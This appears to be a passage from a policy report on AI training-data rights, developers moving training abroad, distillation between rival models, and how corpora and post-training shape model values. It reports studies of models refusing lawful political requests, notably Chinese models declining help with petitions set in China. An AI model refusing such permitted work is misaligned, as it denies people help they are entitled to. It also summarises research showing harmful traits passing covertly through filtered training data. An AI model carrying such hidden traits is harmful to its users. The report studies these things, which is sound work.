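Text is easy to move, since fifteen trillion tokens take up about 60 terabytes and fit on a few large hard drives. Chips and the power to run them are much harder to find, so a developer of large models can train them in only a few places. Governments can also block access to some of those places. Since 19 November 2026 the US has required licences for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and three other countries that host advanced chips for Chinese users. Parekh reports that Moonshot has given up a planned $150 million deal in Indonesia.

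### What makes an activity move

Economists have studied a similar question about factories for decades. The pollution haven hypothesis holds that strict environmental rules push dirty industries into countries with lax ones. Early studies found little evidence of this, possibly because pollution control is a small part of most industries' costs.

Later studies found effects in particular industries. Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, compared 130 American manufacturing industries between 1977 and 1986 and found that net imports from Canada and Mexico rose most in those whose pollution control costs had risen most. Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005), in *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, found that pollution rules have more effect on industries that can move easily, and that the most polluting ones often can't. Battery recycling is a polluting industry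 that could move. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen found that after the US tightened its limit on airborne lead in 2009, exports of used batteries to Mexico rose markedly, and babies born near the Mexican recycling plants were less healthy.

If AI training works the same way, today's opt-outs should lead few developers to relocate. Researchers have found that honouring opt-outs reduces performance only slightly, and the largest training runs depend on scarce chips and power. A law that required permission for every page would give developers a much stronger reason to leave.

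The comparison fails in an important respect, though, because a smelter's old neighbours breathe cleaner air when it moves to Mexico, while German publishers gain nothing when a developer moves its training from Germany to Texas. The developer can go on copying their newspapers and selling the model to Germans, without paying for freight. That makes moving more attractive than it is for a factory, at least for developers small enough to find chips anywhere.

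### Borrowing a dataset

Companies have often trained AI models on data that researchers or volunteers collected. In 2022 the blogger Andy Baio called this "data laundering". One of his examples was WebVid-10M, a set of more than ten million video clips that Oxford University researchers had collected from the stock footage company Shutterstock. Meta used it to train Make-A-Video, a video generator. Meta also trained Llama on Books3, a collection of books that an independent programmer had compiled.

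Using a dataset that someone else collected saves a developer the effort of collecting it, but the developer still needs its own legal basis for copying the works, as it does with LAION's links to pictures. The practical advantage is that a publisher checking its server logs sees the collector's crawler, not the developer's.

It is hard to say how much of this is arbitrage. Meta might have used Books3 simply because it was free and already formatted. Meta also named the collection in its paper on the first Llama, which would have been unwise if the company had wanted to hide its use.

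### Keeping a product out of a strict market

Companies have withheld AI products from Europe in several documented cases. Google launched its chatbot Bard in 180 countries in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator asked for more information. Meta held back its assistant while regulators considered its plan to train on Europeans' posts. In July 2024 it also announced that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. Axios reported that the problem was how Meta could train on European users' data under the GDPR. The licence for Llama 3.2 then barred companies based in the EU from using the multimodal models, though Europeans could still use products that other companies had built with them.

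Withholding a product makes sense only if compliance would cost more than the market is worth, which usually doesn't seem to be the case for large companies. Google's absence lasted about two months. When Italy's data protection authority stopped OpenAI from processing Italians' data in March 2023, the company blocked ChatGPT there, then restored it within a month after adding privacy notices and a form for objecting to training.

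A company can also give people different rights in different places while selling one product everywhere. Cole (2026), in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, describes new terms that let Meta use people's data for AI but allow people in the EU and Britain to object to some of the uses. Meta only needs a way to leave out the posts of people who object, not a separate European model.

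Withholding a product reduces the developer's influence. While Meta AI was missing from Europe, Europeans who wanted an assistant used something else. In the algebra at the start of this report, Meta's share of use, s(d), fell in the strict market, and companies that had stayed gained that share, whether or not they had complied.

### The Lisbon Council's forecast

The fullest recent case for expecting firms to relocate is *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a September brief for the Lisbon Council, a think tank in Brussels. Biga argues that technology capital is highly mobile, so strict limits on text and data mining could send firms to more permissive countries. A pull quote in the brief states that such limits "will trigger the relocation of firms", but the main text describes relocation only as a risk that legislators must consider. Meta funded the six-month project behind the brief.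 The participants listed for Biga's presentation of the work in July included Meta's head of EU affairs and, from the rightholders' side, a vice president of Disney (The Lisbon Council, *The Battle for Data*, 2026).

Biga defends the EU's present opt-out rule against an opt-in rule, under which developers would need permission before using any protected work. In the central scenario, keeping the opt-out preserves €942 billion of additional output in the EU by 2035. A copyright exception with no opt-outs would deliver €1.2 trillion. Biga treats the €258 billion difference as output lost by letting creators refuse.

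These figures depend heavily on the assumption that an opt-in rule would greatly slow the development of AI. Biga measures the €942 billion against an opt-in rule, but also presents it as 79% of what an unrestricted exception would add. Both can be true only if an opt-in rule would lose Europe the entire €1.2 trillion, which would be surprising, since Europeans can use models trained elsewhere. The estimated loss from opt-outs, a fifth of the gains, also looks high if leaving out about 8% of English text barely changes a model's test scores.

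Another industry-funded study, Implement Consulting Group's *The TDM Equation* (2026), also puts the gain from adopting generative AI at €1.2 trillion a year after ten years. But it projects this gain under the current opt-out regime, whereas Biga expects it only without opt-outs. Google and the technology trade association CCIA Europe commissioned the study. Thelle, Tranholm-Mikkelsen and Andersen, who wrote the full report, acknowledge discussions with experts from both sponsors.

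Implement Consulting Group estimates AI's total potential at €1.65 trillion a year, of which only €200 billion would come from producing AI in the EU. Most of the rest would come from using it, so most of the gain could survive even if every developer moved its training outside the EU, as long as they kept selling to Europe. The group also argues that stricter rules would make models worse, citing tests in which performance on complex reasoning fell by 50% without copyrighted data. But losing all copyrighted data is far more drastic than honouring opt-outs, so that figure doesn't contradict the small compliance gap.

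Not all economists who study the same trade-off favour developers. Wolters Kluwer's *European Parliament Study Recommends Statutory Licensing* describes an analysis for the Parliament that uses its own formal model of public welfare and recommends a licence set by law.

Developers' threats to leave can matter even if nobody leaves, because governments may weaken the rules before anyone does. In October 2026 EU member states approved a change to the GDPR that would make it easier to use personal data for AI. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls it "digital expropriation". If that change becomes law, some practices that now count as avoiding the rules will comply with them.

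### How the EU tries to reach training elsewhere

The EU addresses training abroad by regulating the models offered in its market. Recital 106 of the AI Act states that any company placing a general-purpose model on the EU market should have a policy for respecting copyright opt-outs, wherever it trained the model. The stated aim is to prevent companies from gaining an advantage in the EU by following lower copyright standards than the EU's.

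It is uncertain whether the recital can be enforced against developers who train models outside the EU, because a recital explains a law's purpose but creates no duty by itself. The binding text, Article 53, requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Copyright is territorial, so EU law does not ordinarily govern copying in Virginia. A developer could argue that ignoring a German opt-out there breaks no EU rule and that its policy need not mention it. Legal scholars such as João Pedro Quintais have questioned whether a recital can extend EU copyright law to copying abroad. The Commission can reply that the duty comes from the AI Act, which applies because the company sells in Europe.

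A publisher may have another option if judges follow the Munich court's ruling on song lyrics. If memorised text inside a model is a copy, a company that stores or distributes the model in Germany is making copies there, wherever the model was trained. The High Court in London took the opposite view of Stability's model, and under its approach a developer can train a model abroad and bring it into the UK.

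Even a clear duty would be hard to check. The Commission's template for training summaries asks large developers to list the top 10% of the domains they crawled, measured by the amount of content. A newspaper in the remaining 90% could not learn from the summary that it had been crawled. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, also points out that the Act's copyright provisions cover training but not text that a model looks up later to answer a question.

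The Commission can fine a developer that does business in Europe up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model. Training a second large model just for Europe is expensive, so a company that wants to stay in the European market may find it cheaper to honour European opt-outs everywhere. EU rules would then raise the standard in other countries too.

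These penalties have much less force against a company with no European office and a free model. In January 2025 DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had published its model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Thousands of people had already downloaded them, no authority could recall those copies, and anyone in Italy could still run the model.

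### The competition argument

In 2025 American companies argued that because data rules were uneven, the United States should loosen its own. In a March submission to the White House, OpenAI (2025) predicted that Chinese developers would ignore other countries' copyright laws and have almost unlimited access to data. It said that if American developers lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". It also argued that countries that restrict training, or allow opt-outs as the EU does, would give China an advantage, which OpenAI called "copyright arbitrage", while doing little to protect their own writers.

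OpenAI also claimed that American copyright rules would help decide whether AI built on democratic principles or "autocratic, authoritarian AI" from China prevailed. It was predicting almost exactly the kind of selection among developers that this argument describes.

Google made a similar case. Silicon Republic's *US AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes its complaint that copyright and privacy laws can "impede appropriate access to data". In *Copyright and the AI Action Plan* (2025), the copyright scholar Sag also tied fair use to American leadership and urged the government to be ready to act if courts ruled against fair use. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* observes that OpenAI and Meta used DeepSeek's success to justify policies they had wanted before DeepSeek became well known. The companies' commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to check the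 prediction against what happened.

### What happened by late 2026

The strongest public models are still American. According to Parekh, researchers at DeepSeek estimated in October 2026 that the best American models were about three to six months ahead of the best Chinese ones. So the uneven enforcement that already existed was not enough to make American companies lose their lead. During that time, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books, OpenAI paid for news archives, and both companies' crawlers obeyed robots.txt in tests.

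OpenAI's prediction concerned the loss of fair use, a more severe change that hasn't happened. Two judges have ruled for developers on training, and the largest cases are undecided. The leading American developers also didn't get ahead by being scrupulous. Anthropic settled over its pirated books only after it had become a major company. A start-up that had to pay for everything at the beginning might never have grown large enough to afford it. The case shows how a developer could gain by paying late, but not whether Anthropic did, because there is no public information on whether the books improved Claude.

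Computing power explains the American lead better than data does. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026), who work with the research group Epoch AI, used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres. They put it at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with an uncertainty range of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's biggest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Chinese site will reach only 141,000 by early 2028.

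The shortage extends well beyond one site. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. They blame export controls for much of Huawei's difficulty in catching up.

The effect of opt-outs is small by comparison. By DeepMind's 2022 formula, a 70-billion-parameter model that lost 8% of its 15 trillion training tokens could make up for it by being about 7% larger. Training would take about the same amount of compute, because the larger model would train on less text. A developer with plenty of chips can easily train the larger model, although it won't recover facts that appeared only in the missing pages.

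This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of data. Chinese developers trail by only a few months despite having far less computing power, and free use of data could be part of the reason, along with good engineering and distillation. Measuring the effect of data would require comparing developers with similar chips but different data practices, and no such comparison exists.

A model a few months behind the strongest can still win customers. Parekh notes that Chinese models processed the most text in 2026 on OpenRouter, a service through which programmers can reach many companies' models. Those figures leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, so they don't measure AI use as a whole. Programmers probably chose the Chinese models for their low prices and downloadable weights. Avoiding licence fees might contribute to the low prices, though a $50 million news deal is small next to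 the $6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the Horinger site.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation is the form of avoidance with the most evidence of a large benefit. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, called the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, on the answers. The answers condense what the teacher's maker got from its training text, computing power and post-training. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict the use of their models' output to train competing models, but distillation as such is not illegal.

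AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. The use of US models' output to train Chinese ones is well documented, but these projects were open and fairly small.

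In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The government also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, which Nvidia's chief executive disputed (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Researchers quickly pointed out that the government had offered no evidence of distillation, and some credited Kimi K3's technical innovations instead (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

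China's commerce ministry responded with the same charge on 27 July, claiming that many American companies had distilled Chinese models and accusing Washington of double standards (The Straits Times, *China accuses US AI firms of using its data*, 2026). The statement named no companies. The accusation of double standards is easy to understand, because American developers defended training on other people's writing without permission and then objected when others trained on text from their models. A defender of the developers could answer that customers agree to the terms before they get any output, whereas most web pages have no such contract.

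American officials think industrial-scale distillation is the main reason the gap narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was only one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. A rough test of these explanations has been possible since September 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic began policing distillation far more aggressively. Chinese researchers say the American models now put a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts.

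The crackdown on distillation seems to be working. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.AI missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, partly because of the new safeguards. DeepSeek's researchers estimated that the American lead could grow to nine months if distillation stopped completely. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper limit. Subtracting the present gap implies that distillation shortens the lead by three to six months. That is an informal guess by insiders, and the new chip rule arrived so soon afterward that its effect will be hard to separate from that of the crackdown.

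If the guess is roughly right, distillation matters much more than ignoring robots.txt. But it only partly supports premise 5, because a distiller saves mostly on computing and research, and only partly on lawful data. A company that distilled Claude would have an advantage over Anthropic even if every writer in the world had let Anthropic use their work for free.

### Whether the student inherits the teacher's values

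Distillation also affects whose values spread, because a student model may pick up more than skills from its teacher. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. These models copied ChatGPT's confident style and became less likely to produce toxic text, but gained little factual knowledge. Skills can also transfer if the examples suit them. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, and they became much better at mathematics.

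A model can pick up some traits from text that has no visible connection to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any list that didn't fit a strict format, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. Asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before this training. In another experiment, the model that wrote the numbers had learned harmful behaviour, and models trained on them sometimes gave harmful answers too, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

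The mathematics shows why this can happen. Suppose that teacher and student start with identical parameters, and that training then changes the teacher's by a small amount Δ. The student takes one small step toward matching the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs. If the student is minimising squared error, its parameters move by about

η JᵀJ Δ

where η sets the size of the step and J records how strongly each parameter affects the outputs. The overlap between this movement and Δ is

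η ‖JΔ‖²

which is a squared length and so cannot be negative. The student therefore moves toward the teacher's parameters, or at worst sideways, whatever the outputs are about. Since the owl preference is part of Δ, imitating number lists can bring some of it along.

The argument requires teacher and student to share a starting point, and in the experiments the effect generally disappeared when they came from different base models. Moonshot presumably trained Kimi K3 from its own starting parameters, so Claude's values could not have reached it through lists of numbers, but they could have through ordinary answers in which Claude explained a moral problem or declined a request. A developer that collects only code and mathematics would get few such answers.

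If a distilled model inherits its teacher's values, distillation could have the opposite effect on values from the one OpenAI feared. In an invented example, a teacher model has 80% of all use and scores 60 on a test of values, while a rival has 20% and scores 40. The average score, weighted by use, is 56. If the rival takes ten percentage points of use from the teacher and keeps its own values, the average falls to 54. But if the rival gained that share by distilling the teacher, and its score rose to 55 as a result, the average rises to 58.5, so the values the teacher's maker trained in reach more people even though it has lost customers.

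## How far developers and governments override the training text

A company that dislikes what its model learned from the web can use post-training to make it answer differently. If every developer did this thoroughly, the texts missing from the corpus would hardly matter, and each model would have the values its developer chose. Much of the argument would then depend on premise 6, that developers choose differently. The corpus matters more if post-training is shallow or doesn't cover most subjects.

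### Written principles

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents about how their models should behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its document, the Model Spec, around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

The order of authority is a better guide to whose values the model gets than the list of values, since hardly anyone opposes honesty or care. OpenAI sets the outer limits, companies that build products on the model direct it within those limits, and users direct it within whatever the companies allow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the Spec is the only source of instructions at the highest level. Most of the other rules are defaults that customers can change.

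*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, by default, the model should approach political questions objectively, but it can take a side when someone asks it to. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that its models don't choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But OpenAI can't avoid this entirely, because somebody there has to decide what counts as harm and which questions have more than one reasonable answer.

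Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution*, which the company describes as the "final authority" on its vision for Claude. Anthropic uses the document at several stages of training and has Claude produce training examples from it. The company has also given up its copyright in the text, so a rival could lawfully train a model on the same principles.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks OpenAI's October revision widened the difference. In that revision, OpenAI removed passages about kindness, loving humanity and being curious. OpenAI described them as style guidance, but Mowshowitz thinks they were much more than that. On party politics, though, the two companies want nearly the same thing. In its constitution, Anthropic also asks for even-handedness and discourages unsolicited political opinions. Judging by these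 documents, premise 6 is fairly weak for the political stances of the two companies' models.

The documents are evidence of what the companies intend, and both companies admit their models fall short of those intentions. Models from the same company can also differ. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) analysed 300,000 real conversations to compare the values that different Claude models express, and notes that each model had slightly different character training. A developer's score v(d) in the earlier algebra therefore applies to a particular model and may change with the next release.

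### What feedback can change

Human feedback is another way to set a chatbot's values. Raters read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developer uses many of these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying from what it would have written before this training.

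If this training worked perfectly, the odds between two possible answers a and b would become

q(a)/q(b) = [q₀(a)/q₀(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

where q₀ is an answer's probability before the training, q is its probability afterward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the raters have no preference, the two scores are equal, the exponential is 1, and the old odds survive unchanged. So a stance from pretraining can last simply because nobody asked the raters about it.

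Suppose a model starts out giving a pro-government answer 80% of the time and a critical one 20%. If the reward model scores the critical answer 3β higher, the pro-government share falls to about 17%. If a different corpus had started the model at 70%, the same feedback would bring it down to about 10%. The feedback reverses the usual answer in both cases, but narrows the gap between the two corpora only from 10 points to about 6.

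Real training stops short of this ideal, and training a model on one question also affects its answers to others. But the formula may help explain why Waight and colleagues found that commercial chatbots describe governments without a free press more favourably in the local language. American companies probably ask few raters to compare answers in Vietnamese about Vietnam's government, for example.

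Raters can also introduce values that no document specifies. In 2023 Stanford researchers compared the answers of OpenAI's models with American opinion polls. Models that had only been pretrained gave answers closest to those of moderate people with lower incomes, while models tuned with human feedback answered more like liberal, wealthy and well-educated people.

### Standing instructions and filters

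A developer can change a finished model's answers without further training by adding instructions that the model reads before every conversation. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began posting antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler. xAI blamed instructions that had encouraged Grok to offend people, and removed them. The web text Grok had learned from stayed the same throughout.

Filters are separate programs that check a user's question or a model's answer. When DeepSeek's app became popular in January 2025, users saw it start to answer questions about sensitive subjects in Chinese politics and then erase its answers. Anyone who downloaded the model's weights got the model without that filter.

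### Comparing models by country

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, compared 19 models from eight countries. They asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures in whichever of the UN's six official languages it supported. In a new conversation, they showed the model its description and asked it to rate, on a five-point scale, how favorably the writer seemed to view the person. This avoids asking a model directly for its opinions, which tends to produce inconsistent answers.

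The researchers used 61 labels to mark the causes each figure supported or opposed, then averaged the ratings for each label. A single axis, running from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounted for 54.7% of the variation among models and languages. A second axis, with criticism of China at one end, accounted for 11.3%. Both the language of the question and the developer's region affected where a model fell. Western models were more favourable to figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. Russian models were more favourable to supporters of Russia and the Soviet Union.

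The sharpest contrast was between Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English. The American models gave higher ratings to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The Chinese models gave higher ratings mostly to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. But the two groups differed in both language and developer, so this comparison can't show how much each contributes.

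Buyl and colleagues infer from the regional differences that developers' choices matter, in addition to the text available in each language. They count the choice of training text among these choices, so the influence of developers partly overlaps with that of the training text. They did not try to identify causes. The regional averages also combine models that answered in different sets of languages, so some of the apparent effect of region may come from language. And because each model rated its own descriptions, a model that rates neutral prose as positive could look more favourable than it is.

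Silma, a Saudi model in the sample, is adapted from a small model in Google's Gemma family. It scored at the conservative end of the main axis, while Google's Gemini scored far toward the progressive end. This suggests that later training can move a model far from where its original developer left it, although Gemma and Gemini are different models and questions in Arabic may explain part of the gap.

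Models from the same country differed too. Gemini was more favourable to figures who stood for inclusion and sustainability, and Grok to those who stood for national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. That fits a popular view of the two companies. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were similar to Grok, and Meta's to Gemini, which few people would have predicted from the politics of the companies' leaders. In China, Baidu's model favoured centralised planning, while Alibaba's was more favourable to sustainability and disadvantaged groups. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu was aiming at Chinese customers and Alibaba at international ones, which would mean that the models reflect their markets as much as their creators' beliefs.

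These models date from 2024, before several companies rewrote their principles. Newer work has confirmed some of the pattern for China. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Pan and Xu, which found that Chinese models refuse politically sensitive requests substantially more often than foreign ones, especially on topics that are sensitive in China. Waight and colleagues' newer comparison of 37 countries varied the language of the question rather than the nationality of the developer. No one seems to have repeated the full comparison with 2026 models.

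### When the law selects text by what it says

Copyright law and opt-outs remove text whose owner objects, but China also has rules that remove text because of its content. According to Liu and colleagues, the country's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability.

In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document with instructions for building a training corpus. Before collecting text from a source, a developer must sample it. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful, a category that includes both pornography and calls to subvert the state, the developer must leave out the whole source. Developers must also exclude information that Chinese cybersecurity law requires networks to block.

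The 5% rule can remove much more than the forbidden text. If 6% of a foreign newspaper's articles break Chinese content rules, a developer that follows the law must also exclude the other 94%. The newspaper can't prevent this by licensing its archive, even for free. So r(g), the fraction of a source that compliance removes, can reach one because of the views the source publishes.

Chinese law is meant to narrow the range of views, whereas in Premise 2 the narrowing is a side effect of some kinds of website opting out more than others. A Chinese developer that ignored the law would have a more varied corpus than one that obeyed it, so stricter and more even enforcement would make Chinese models less diverse.

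Companies publish so little about their training data that it is hard to tell how closely they follow these rules, but DeepSeek described some of its filtering in a 2024 paper on its V2 model. The company removed contentious content, such as values influenced by regional cultures, to keep the model from taking sides. It reported that V2 then did worse on a set of moral questions that it associated with American values. DeepSeek didn't attribute the filtering to Chinese law, and an American developer could do the same for its own reasons.

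The 2024 document also covers a model's answers. Developers must keep a list of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them in a test. They also need a list of at least 500 questions that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, and it may refuse no more than 5% of these. A company therefore can't comply by having its model refuse everything political.

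### What models decline to help with

In 2026, Liu and colleagues tested four models from American companies, four from Chinese companies and two small open-weight models. They wrote requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity on 18 topics and changed only the setting, which was either Chinese cities, a foreign democracy or invented towns. Some requests asked for help organising other people, and others only for help expressing an opinion. The table shows how often the models refused the English requests.

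| Developers | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in invented towns | Organising people | Expressing an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |
| Open-weight (one of each) | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 48.6% | 5.6% |

Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers changed only the place names, to Chinese ones, it declined and pointed the user to official channels. General caution about politics can't explain the difference.

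The Chinese models also refused 53.7% of requests to organise people in favour of the government, but only 41.7% of requests to criticise it without organising anyone. Political scientists have found a similar pattern in the censorship of Chinese social media, where officials tolerate a good deal of complaint but act quickly against anything that could bring a crowd together. The models refuse more plain criticism than that research would suggest.

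In Chinese, the difference between requests set in China and abroad shrank from 62 percentage points to about 20, partly because the models more often deflected, for instance by recommending official channels without openly refusing. Deflections made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. A limit on refusals like the one in the 2024 document would give developers a reason to prefer deflection, although Liu and colleagues did not test this.

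The comparison between countries was much less clear than the one between settings. On a separate set of harmful requests, the gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger for political requests than for others. But about a quarter of the 70 ways to split the eight models into two groups of four gave a result at least that large. Leaving out two of the American models removed the gap.

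American models also refused requests set in China more often than the same requests set elsewhere, though no Chinese law required it. Perhaps their developers trained them to avoid putting users in danger, since organising a petition is riskier in Shanghai than in Atlanta. The same motive could explain some of the Chinese models' refusals. Liu and colleagues can't separate regulation from other causes, such as general safety training or training data full of state media. They also counted blocks by a company's own content filter as refusals, so some of the 86% may come from those filters rather than the models.

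### Whether post-training lasts

Ceron and colleagues, who compared training data with models' stances, also followed OLMo 3 through its stages of training. On all eight policy issues, the pretrained model already leaned in the same direction as the finished one, so they think the match between data and model was largely in place before post-training began. Post-training mostly made the lean stronger. The conversations used in its first stage favoured one side more heavily than the pretraining text did on five of the eight issues.

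OLMo's developers were not trying to change its politics, so this is evidence about what happens by default. Researchers who do try can shift a model's politics, but not by much. Ceron and colleagues cite earlier experiments that made models slightly less left-leaning, and other work showing that a change made in one language carries over to others.

That last result seems to conflict with Waight and colleagues' finding that commercial models answer differently in Chinese and English about the same government, but both could be true. A model may have the same general lean to the left or right in every language, while its answers about a particular country's leaders may depend more on what people wrote in the language of the question. Companies may also never have trained their models on those particular questions, so there would be no correction to carry over between languages.

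Further training can undo earlier post-training. In 2024 researchers at Peking University trained models to behave in a certain way and then trained them on examples of the opposite. The models quickly lost the first behaviour and drifted back toward how they had behaved after pretraining. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models pretrained on more text. A company that adapts someone else's model for customer service might therefore unintentionally restore tendencies the original developer had suppressed.

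In February 2025 Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's open-weight model R1 that it had retrained to answer questions about subjects censored in China. Researchers at Northeastern University later found that when a smaller version was compressed to use less memory per parameter, it went back to refusing such questions. The retraining seems to have hidden the original behaviour without removing it.

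Few users alter an open-weight model to remove a government's restrictions. Most people use a chatbot through its maker's app, and a business that downloads a model will usually care more about price and accuracy than about how it answers questions about Chinese history. But the ability to alter these models still limits how far a government can spread its restrictions through them, because a single company can publish an altered version for everyone else.

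### Stance, cultural knowledge and refusals

The training corpus probably explains why models take similar political stances, and developers' choices explain much of how they differ. The public corpora that Ceron and colleagues studied all lean the same way on every issue, and the models trained on them lean that way too, with few exceptions. Developers can move a model away from that shared starting point. Silma appears to be one example, and Grok is a more abrupt one. Developers are likely to do this on famous controversies, where a biased answer would embarrass them. The corpus therefore has the most influence on subjects that no one at the company thought to test, such as how a model describes a minister in a small country. Opt-outs should affect political stance mainly on such subjects.

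The corpus matters more for cultural knowledge. Raters can teach a model to be polite about Māori customs, but post-training uses too little text to supply the thousands of details that the model never read. Developers still have a great deal of influence through what they choose to collect. A Chinese company that followed the 5% rule, for instance, could lose most foreign reporting on China. None of the comparisons by country measured cultural knowledge directly, so the judgement that the corpus matters more relies on how training works and on the experiments with Norwegian text.

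Whether a model refuses a request depends mostly on its developer and the governments that regulate that developer. A model fresh from pretraining has little tendency to refuse anything. The best evidence for premise 6 is Liu and colleagues' finding that models will help with a petition in Canada but not with the same petition in China. A lack of sympathetic accounts of Chinese protest in the training text might contribute to this pattern, but it would not easily explain why models also decline to organise rallies in support of the government.

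Those refusals have little to do with data rights, however. Chinese developers would have the same reasons to restrict political answers even if they paid for every article they used. Uneven enforcement of copyright and opt-outs could spread these restrictions only indirectly, by helping Chinese models win users.

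## Policies that would reduce the distortion

Some policies would reduce one kind of selection and make the other worse. If every developer honoured every opt-out, nobody would gain by ignoring them, but every model would be trained on a corpus short of reputable news. Letting developers ignore opt-outs would restore the missing text and remove the disadvantage to careful developers, but people who had refused could no longer keep their text out of training. The table compares six proposals on both effects.

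| Proposal | Less selection among texts? | Less selection among developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on market access | No; they could spread the skew to more models | Yes, among companies that sell in the market |
| Payment without a veto | Yes, for text that developers can lawfully reach | Yes, where developers actually pay |
| Broad training exceptions with liability for outputs | Partly; publishers could still use paywalls | Yes, if most large countries adopt them |
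| International alignment | Depends on the shared rule | Yes, if countries enforce it |
| Public corpora | Partly, and most in small languages | Partly, by helping developers that can't afford licences |
| Steps that developers take alone | Partly; shares return but lost content doesn't | No |

### Conditions on market access

A country can't easily police copying abroad, but it can control which products companies offer its residents. Baroness Beeban Kidron, a digital rights campaigner, proposed that Britain do this in January 2025, and the House of Lords backed her amendments by 145 votes to 126, according to Morningstar's *UK government defeat in Lords over protecting copyright from AI*.

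The proposed amendments to the UK's Data (Use and Access) Bill would have applied UK copyright law to crawlers and general-purpose models wherever the copying took place. HSF Kramer's *Data Use and Access Bill amendments could require transparency from webcrawlers* (2025) explains that they would have covered services that had a significant number of British users or targeted the British market. Developers would also have had to disclose enough for authors to find out whether a model had trained on their work. Kidron, in *Submission to the Data (Use and Access) Bill*, rejects the complaint that this would expose trade secrets. She argues that authors would learn only about their own work, and that a developer that had bought licences would already have the records.

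The House of Commons overturned the amendment more than once, as Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) records. Wiggin's *AI and Copyright* reports that the government does not plan to change the law for models developed abroad while Getty's case against Stability AI is under appeal.

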